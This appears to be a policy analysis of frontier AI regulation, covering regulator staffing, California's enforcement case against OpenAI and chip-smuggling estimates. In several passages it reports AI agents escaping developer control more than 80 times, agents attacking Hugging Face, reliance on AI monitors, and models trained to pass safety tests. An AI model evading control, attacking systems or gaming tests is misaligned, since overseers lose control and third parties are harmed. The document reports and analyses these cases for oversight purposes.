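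Staff losses don't explain all of the delay. Tom's Hardware gives an average of 38 days for 2023 and 76 for the first half of 2025, but BIS's own average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to have come before most of the departures, unless the two sources count differently. Review at the top was a narrower bottleneck, because Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler reportedly insisted on looking at nearly every application personally. With 30,500 applications and 250 working days of eight hours, that would leave under four minutes for each one. Months after the White House had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, Nvidia had not sold any there. A few important cases like this may be stuck without much effect on the agency's yearly average, which includes thousands of routine decisions.

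### A staffing estimate for ten developers

Suppose an authority supervises ten developers, and each submits three major models a year. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show which parts of the work matter most. A staff-year is 44 working weeks.

| Task | Assumption | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing models | 30 reviews, each with 8 people for 8 weeks | 44 |
| Day-to-day supervision | 3 people for each developer | 30 |
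| Inspections | 2 a year for each developer, each with 4 people for 3 weeks | 5 |
| Investigating incidents | 20 a year, each with 5 people for 6 weeks | 14 |
| Legal cases | A permanent team | 10 |
| Management, security and standards | 35% on top of the rest | 36 |
| Total | | 139 |

That is about the size of the EU AI Office in 2025. At the nuclear regulator's hourly rate, which already includes overhead, the first five rows would cost about $58 million a year, excluding computing for tests. That comes to $5.8 million per developer and $1.9 million per model, and the per-model figure is less than half the drug regulator's fee. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year can afford this.

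The estimate depends most on the number of models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If all ten developers kept up that pace, they would submit about 90 models a year, and the authority would need about 256 staff and $106 million. It could save a good deal by giving small updates a short check and reserving the full review for new models, but it would have to define "small" in a way that developers could not easily exploit.

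Incidents could also overwhelm the plan. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. At the rate in the table, fully investigating 80 incidents at this one company would take about 55 staff-years. Many of the incidents were probably minor, but someone would have to review each one to find out which.

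The authority would probably find it harder to hire 139 people than to pay them. It would need testers who can find dangers the developers missed, and the developers offer the same people much higher salaries.

### Licensing compared with disclosure

A disclosure law needs far fewer officials than licensing. Suppose the same ten developers file ten safety frameworks, 30 model reports, 40 quarterly summaries and 100 incident reports a year. If officials spend four weeks on each framework, two on each model report, one on each summary and half a week on each incident report, they need about four staff-years. Adding ten investigators and lawyers and the same 35% overhead brings the total to about 19 people, a seventh of the licensing estimate.

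California, New York and Illinois have all chosen mandatory transparency, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The report defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that requiring reports instead of approval leaves developers free to experiment and lets a state base later rules on harms that have actually occurred.

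The best argument for disclosure over licensing is that licensing delays releases. In the estimate above, a licence takes at least eight weeks. At nine releases a year, a developer finishes a new model about every six weeks, so the next model would often be ready before officials had decided on the last one. Users would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. If the queue grew as it did at BIS, the authority would be deciding on models that developers had already replaced.

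The two approaches also lead to different mistakes. Suppose there are 90 releases in a year, two of them dangerous, and a review catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly holds up 5% of harmless ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous releases and blocks 4.4 harmless ones. Under a disclosure law, nobody blocks the harmless models, but both dangerous ones are released and the authorities respond only after a problem appears. That may be acceptable when the harm is moderate and a company can fix or withdraw the model, but it is a poor choice when the harm could be very large or the weights are already public.

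Licensing also shifts the burden of withheld information to the developer, because an applicant that withholds it gets no licence and earns nothing from the model. Under a disclosure law, the company keeps operating while officials ask again and possibly go to court for an answer. The staff savings from a disclosure law therefore depend on cooperation, and a single uncooperative developer can use up much of them. California's complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides the attorney general.

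*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes California's law as a mixture in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check what the companies say about those practices. The report recommends stronger arrangements for testing models and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. Officials would need both to do the checking, and events in 2026 showed that California had little of either.

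### Enforcement so far

In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for the next three releases and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

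This accusation required no inspection, because the promise was specific and the model documents were public, so anyone could compare them. A disclosure law should work this way, though such easy checking also gives developers a reason to promise less next time. The Midas Project cannot take OpenAI to court over it, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's publication and reporting duties, as Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act* explains.

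The law's incident reporting worked less well. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

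So the attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to general powers. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, citing California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He wants penalties and a court order to make the company fix the problem.

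In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026), reporting on the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but had received no reply by publication. If Bonta is right, one of the world's most visible AI companies was able, for at least seven weeks, to withhold most of what investigators in its home state wanted to know.

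A state might learn more from direct access to a company's systems than from documents. According to Johnson, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them. Inspectors could test how well such monitoring works instead of asking the company to describe it. Two people working on this for three weeks would use six person-weeks, half of what the staffing estimate allows for a single inspection. But the regulator would need a legal right to that access, because otherwise only companies that expect to do well would agree to be inspected.

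The European Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so the absence of any announced fine on a frontier developer is unsurprising. Most of its early work will probably be private discussions with providers, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is supervising patiently or doing nothing.

The White House accord relies on auditors hired by the companies. The six companies have until 31 December 2026 to appoint them, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in December. The companies are therefore choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. Since the accord is voluntary, an auditor who found a serious problem would have no obvious authority to report it to.

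California Attorney General Bonta seems to have concluded that the state needs stronger powers. In December he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### The cost of complying

No good public figure exists yet for what frontier AI rules cost companies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, collects evidence from other fields. An average firm spends an estimated 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks that regulation requires. California put the initial cost of its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. In the nuclear industry, quality requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of a plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel.

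The privacy figure is a poor guide to the total cost of frontier rules because it covers a huge number of ordinary businesses, whereas the frontier rules cover perhaps a dozen developers. The nuclear figures are more worrying because they show how proving that something is safe can add to the cost of every component. A licensing authority that demanded documents for each dataset and software update could raise developers' costs in a similar way.

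Waiting is probably the largest cost. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, an eight-week review costs the developer about $150 million in lost or postponed sales, more than 25 times its $5.8 million share of the authority's budget. Such a developer would gladly pay for more reviewers if they shortened the queue.

Fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller firms. A fixed cost of $5.8 million is 0.06% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but nearly 6% for one that spends $100 million. After the EU's privacy regulation came into force, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared, according to a working paper that LawAI cites. Current AI laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers, but a lower compute threshold would bring it back. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise compliance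 for new entrants.

LawAI's paper argues that AI will make much of this work cheap. AI systems can already do part of the work of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and future ones should be able to run safety tests, write the required reports, watch for incidents and answer the regulator's questions. Legislators could therefore use what the paper calls an automatability trigger, a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it.

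The paper's example is a ban on exporting some models' weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and make it much easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms, and have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each.

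This would help small firms by limiting what any company has to pay, but it could also delay a rule for too long. A model could become able to help build a pathogen before a cheap test for that ability exists, and the ban would then not protect the public when it was needed. LawAI's paper accepts this risk and leaves legislators to choose based on whether they fear acting too early or too late.

Even with 1% error rates, a test can raise more false alarms than true ones when dangerous models are rare. If companies test 1,000 models and five are dangerous, the test will flag about ten harmless models along with the five dangerous ones, and people would have to examine all 15. An error rate measured on ordinary models also may not hold for a model whose developer has trained it to pass.

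The paper lists some duties that will stay expensive anyway: physical security, tests that need human participants and compulsory waiting periods. Automation has limits for the regulator too. If AI did three-quarters of the model reviews in the staffing estimate, the total would fall from 139 people to about 95. Most of those left would be supervisors, inspectors, investigators and lawyers, whose work involves getting information from people who may not want to give it.

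The paper also suggests that regulators could inspect a firm less often if it uses approved compliance software properly. When a firm intends to comply, this would save money for both the firm and the regulator. But fewer inspections make violations less likely to be detected, and a determined violator would have a strong incentive to install the software and hide its forbidden work from it. Some inspections would therefore have to remain random and unannounced, whatever the software reported.

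### Employees, company information and capture

Employees can tell the authorities what a company leaves out of its reports. Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 39% (1 − 0.99^50). If better legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. Few other measures could raise the detection rate for so little money. But colleagues influence one another and often own shares in the company, so the true figures are probably lower. They will also fall if AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will know about a violation. If only ten people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18%.

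SB 53 requires large developers to set up confidential reporting channels for staff. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee makes an initial case, the company must prove that it acted for other reasons. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law still covers anyone who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, so the gap is mostly in protection for people who report legal but dangerous activity. An engineer on a product team who sees an alarming but lawful experiment has the least protection. If staff take their warnings to journalists or publish open letters while the official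 channel stays almost empty, they probably don't trust it.

Regulators will depend heavily on the companies' own information whatever the law says, because the companies have the models, the logs and most of the experts. One way to measure this dependence is to record who discovers serious incidents first. If victims, journalists or outside researchers find many that the developer has never reported, the reports are incomplete. On this measure the system failed in July 2026, when Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI could not have reported what it had not noticed, but a rule on how closely developers must monitor their tests might have helped. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, which researchers will be able to compare with incidents that became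 public in other ways.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Anderljung and colleagues think a shortage of expertise makes this more likely, because officials who cannot check a technical claim end up accepting it. They suggest hiring specialists, taking independent advice, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This shows how much of the expertise was in the industry from the start, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

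Staff movements are the easiest sign to observe but one of the weakest. One contributor to the Carnegie report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, is now at OpenAI. There are so few specialists that some movement is unavoidable, and banning it might leave the regulator with nobody who understands the technology. A move is more suspicious when an official joins a company soon after deciding in its favour.

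The companies' motives for requesting regulation are also hard to judge. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen a law it had once opposed. The company may have changed its mind after the attack. It may also have preferred rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to afford. One clue is whether the changes it wants would have caught its own failures, as monitoring requirements for internal tests would have, but paperwork for every new developer would not.

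Better evidence of capture comes from the regulator's decisions. A regulator may be captured if it rarely refuses or attaches conditions, copies its conditions from the applicant's proposal, or gives no written reasons. A high approval rate is not enough to show this, since companies may withdraw weak applications or improve them after talking to officials. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal year 2023. The report that Kessler told companies they could call him to get a licence approved is more troubling. A phone call leaves no record for an auditor or a court to examine, and companies that can reach the Under Secretary get an advantage unrelated to safety. Career specialists also seem to have lost influence. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from the office of Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, quotes her blaming much of the agency's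 trouble on its leaders' distrust of these specialists.

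## What chip export controls have caught and missed

US export controls on AI chips are the closest test of enforcing a frontier AI rule against people who want to break it. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a BIS licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023 and extended it in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. An established agency enforces the controls, and offenders can go to prison.

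Chip export controls should be easier to enforce than a rule on training, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number and one American company designs most of the chips that smugglers want. If large numbers are smuggled anyway, a rule about what people do with chips they already own will probably be evaded more.

### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays manufacturers in Asia to make them. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers, which they sell to distributors, cloud companies or the organisations that will use them. A server may change hands several more times. US law applies after the first sale, so a company in Southeast Asia that legally buys a server breaks the law if it sends the server to China without a licence. Moving a controlled item from its declared buyer to a forbidden one is called diversion.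 Every sale creates an opportunity for diversion, because the seller usually knows only the next buyer and has already been paid when the goods move on.

The companies do make checks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, describes a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person. Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips among its diversions, and that list excludes attempts known to have failed.

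Inspectors can also find that chips are missing without learning where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage, or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Nvidia says it follows the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The Megaspeed count suggests that Nvidia can learn a good deal by visiting a large customer, but it has no power to search a warehouse if the owner refuses.

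The last sales in the chain are the hardest to stop, because selling these chips is legal inside China.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. It excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which US rules generally allow.

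Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods that should give about the same answer, because smugglers have to get a chip out of the legal supply chain and then sell it.

The first method starts with known diversions. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of this total and Megaspeed's missing chips for another 39%, while some of the smallest entries involve a few dozen chips or fewer.

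Epoch AI then estimated how much of the alleged total reached China and what share of all smuggling the allegations represent. Its central estimate for that share, the detection rate, is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the estimate puts the top at 60%). It based this partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion involves financial fraud. It also assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier sales.

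The choice of detection rate changes the total enormously:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 known) | Total after discounting the allegations (153,000 known) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's median for this method is about 530,000, less than half the result of dividing 282,000 by 25%, mainly because Epoch AI discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case reached China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. At the middle of each range, the known total falls to about 191,000 (three-quarters of 141,000 for Super Micro, half of 111,000 for Megaspeed, and the remaining 30,000). Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives 612,000.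 The rest of the difference presumably comes from how the simulation combines the ranges.

The discounted totals at detection rates of 80% and 10% are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. So most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe directly.

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might have sold. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. For that year Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, would have sold 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks only about 82% of smuggled chips pass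 through dealers, because some buyers arrange their own imports, so the total would be about 146,000. For both years together, the full version of this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the first, and the lower end of the combined range (290,000) is higher than the lower end of either method's range. Averaging narrows a range when the errors are independent, but the two methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

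Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The chips in documented smuggling allegations alone equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of a little over a million H100-equivalents. On that basis, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's capacity at the low end of Epoch AI's range and almost three-fifths at the high end.

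### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist, at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated chip smuggling for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on their figure to estimate smuggling for 2025. Epoch AI compared both estimates with its own results. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals. Medians generally don't add, so the yearly medians don't sum exactly to the totals.

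| Period and unit | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
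| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), combined | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's count of chips for 2025 is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their capacity is 54% higher. The capacity gap is larger because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second method uses the CNAS approach and its number of sellers. If reporters badly misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. The documented diversions are the most independent check, and they at least suggest that the lowest CNAS figures for 2024 were too low for the period as a whole.

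### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the largest chip-smuggling case so far. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded a server maker and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in Taiwan as one of its general managers, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

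Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and finally to China in unmarked boxes. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no exact figure for the rest, but allege that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction also went to China.

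As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

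The defendants and their associates allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025, and reused some for a Commerce Department visit in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas beforehand.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has left the board and pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about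 the scheme. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

If the allegations are true, several layers of checking added much less protection than they seemed to. If a paperwork review, a company audit and a government visit each had an independent 50% chance of catching a diversion, only one diversion in eight would get past all three. But these checks were not independent, because people inside the company could influence the first two and the same replicas could be used for both inspections. An inspector who had switched on a few machines, or asked the local electricity company how much power the site used, would have had evidence that the defendants could not easily fake. Location verification, in which the chip helps to prove where it is, has a similar advantage.

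The case also shows that smuggling can be detected too late to stop it. The arrests came ten months after the $510 million of servers had shipped. Epoch AI's 25% detection rate counts any smuggling that the authorities or the press discover, however late. Enforcement could be stopping more or less than 25% of the chips that smugglers try to get into China, because the estimate leaves out failed attempts.

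### What BIS has to work with

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) said that BIS had $122 million and 299 positions for enforcement in fiscal year 2026, and 25 enforcement officials overseas. The sales alleged in the Super Micro case were worth about 20 times that $122 million. Kessler also said that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

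The Bureau of Industry and Security checks every kind of controlled goods, including chips. In fiscal year 2025, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. These are official visits to confirm that an item's location and use match what the exporter declared. All but 54 took place after shipment, and officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. If 25 officials split that 88% equally, each would do about 65 checks a year, more than one a week. They would have little time to count thousands of servers in a warehouse, and even less to switch them on.

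The bureau's investigations led to 65 convictions that year. Those convicted included people who had smuggled guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The pace seems to be rising, with 162 indictments in calendar year 2025, up from 112 in 2024. Constantin reports that in early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

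The administration requested $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, with 65 officials overseas. The total BIS budget would rise 91.5% to $450 million, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*.

Congress has not approved the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give BIS the full $450 million, and a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give it $414 million. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and the government is running on a stopgap that extends current spending through 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). A senator on the Appropriations Committee expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On 3 December,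 Senate leaders were still trying to combine a stopgap with other bills (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Unless the next stopgap makes an exception for BIS, most of the new positions will have to wait.

BIS may not receive all the enforcement funding the administration requests. Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement arm, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that the administration had asked for a 123% increase for fiscal year 2026. BIS received $122 million, about 40% more than the $87 million Peters reported for the previous year. The White House budget office also withheld $20 million in March 2025, or 10.5% of the bureau's total budget, according to senators cited in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

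Both committees' bills would also let BIS pay rewards to informers, which could be one of the cheaper ways to detect more violations. People had to make, move and relabel the dummy servers, and a large enough reward might persuade a warehouse worker or shipping clerk to report the scheme.

### Would more agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*.

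The claim would have held for the enforcement arm as a whole in fiscal year 2025. Peters told Congress that the arm received $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total is about $278 million, or 3.2 times its funding. The true return was lower, because the FBI and federal prosecutors also worked on many of these cases and the $87 million does not include their costs.

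But a year's total can depend on one large case. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. Without that case, the enforcement arm would still have brought in about twice its funding. In calendar year 2024, however, all of BIS's penalties came to only about $16 million. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that civil penalties had already doubled from the 2025 level. A $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, was more than enough to double the total by itself.

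The budget request would add 370 positions for $179 million, or about $484,000 each. Collections in fiscal year 2025 were $278 million, or about $930,000 for each of the following year's 299 positions. To break even, a new position would have to bring in slightly more than half that average. This is possible because BIS has leads it cannot follow up, but agents probably pursue the most promising cases first, and new agents need time to learn the work. Revenue from fines will also fall if enforcement starts to deter violations.

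The largest fines have also come from established companies with money and reputations to protect: Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch (which agreed to pay $36 million). A smuggler who works through a pass-through company may leave very little to collect. An agency that had to fund itself from fines would therefore have a reason to investigate large companies' past sales instead of warehouses in Southeast Asia.

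A better test is the cost of keeping a chip out of China. If the additional $179 million a year stopped a tenth of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025, it would cost about $3,700 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Super Micro case sold for about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. Nobody knows whether the new staff would stop a tenth, but if they did, the spending could be worthwhile even if they never collected a fine.

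Peters also wants higher penalties. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which gives a smuggler a gross gain of 50% to 100% of what the chips cost. If a quarter of violations led to the maximum penalty, the expected loss would be 50% of the transaction's value, just enough to cancel the smallest gain. At 10%, it would be 20%, and many detected violations never lead to a penalty. Prison sentences also deter smugglers, but only those whom American courts can reach.

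### Have the controls worked?

The case that the controls have failed is that they were supposed to keep advanced chips out of China, but smuggled chips may now provide a third of its AI computing capacity. Buyers willing to pay the premium also did not have to wait very long for the newer generation. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began diverting B200s in April 2025, and the Financial Times found soon afterwards that B200s were the most sought-after and widely available chips on the black market.

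However, smuggling is expensive and awkward, and the controls may have kept out many more chips than they let through. At the Super Micro price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion through legal channels. A premium of 50% to 100% would add $6 billion to $12 billion, a large extra expense for Chinese developers. Many orders were also small. One seller told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that size, a developer would need about 40 orders to assemble a cluster of 10,000. If smuggled chips are a third of China's capacity and 3% of the world's, China has about 9% of the world's total. That is a small share for the main rival of the United States, but the limits of Chinese chipmaking and changes in what each government allows also help explain it.

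The premium on smuggled chips is an uncertain guide to how much smuggling raised the price of computing. Before the April 2025 ban, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined capacity of about 220,000 H100s. Smugglers then sold at least $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, which Epoch AI estimates had the capacity of about 44,000 H100s. Buyers of smuggled chips therefore got about a fifth of the H20s' arithmetic capacity for about a twentieth of the money. This comparison understates the value of the H20, which is slow at arithmetic by design but useful for running finished models. Even so, for a developer that wanted chips for training, the black market may have been cheaper than buying legally.

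The evidence also cannot show how much smuggling the controls prevented. The price premium suggests that supply fell short of demand, but doesn't show by how much. The known cases could mean that enforcement is improving or that smuggling is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the volume of smuggling roughly tripled in 2025, partly because the H20 ban made it more profitable.

Whether the controls have worked depends on their purpose. If the aim is to give American developers more computing capacity than their Chinese rivals, a partial barrier is useful and a leak of a third may be tolerable. Delaying a Chinese project or raising its costs would then count as success, even if the project eventually got its chips. The same leak would be disastrous for a ban on large training runs. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of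 2025 would equal about 29,000 H100s in capacity. A developer running all of them in one cluster at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 100 days. The arrests came ten months after the alleged diversion. To enforce a ban, the authorities would have to find such a cluster within weeks, and the total number of smuggled chips would matter less than whether any one buyer could put enough of them together.

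## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centres

Undeclared capacity means chips or data centres that the enforcer does not know about, such as a hidden cluster of smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that the authorities must monitor any group of chips large enough to break the rule. They divide this work into three tasks: keeping monitored sites compliant, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding capacity that is already outside it.

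Tracking new chips makes the search for hidden ones much easier. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the undeclared stock can't grow, and the authorities only have to find the chips that were outside monitored sites when tracking began. If new chips keep reaching undeclared sites, the authorities have to keep searching for as long as the rule is in force.

Known sites are the easiest to control. Inspectors can work in the building, use cameras and power meters to see when the chips are running, and rerun part of a developer's declared work to check whether the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. A lower compute threshold adds sites but doesn't make each one harder to monitor.

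Hidden sites get harder to find as the threshold falls, because smaller sites can then break the rule, and they look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect enforcement to fail there first. Two of the eight proposals they compared have no measure for finding hidden sites.

### Following chips from the factory

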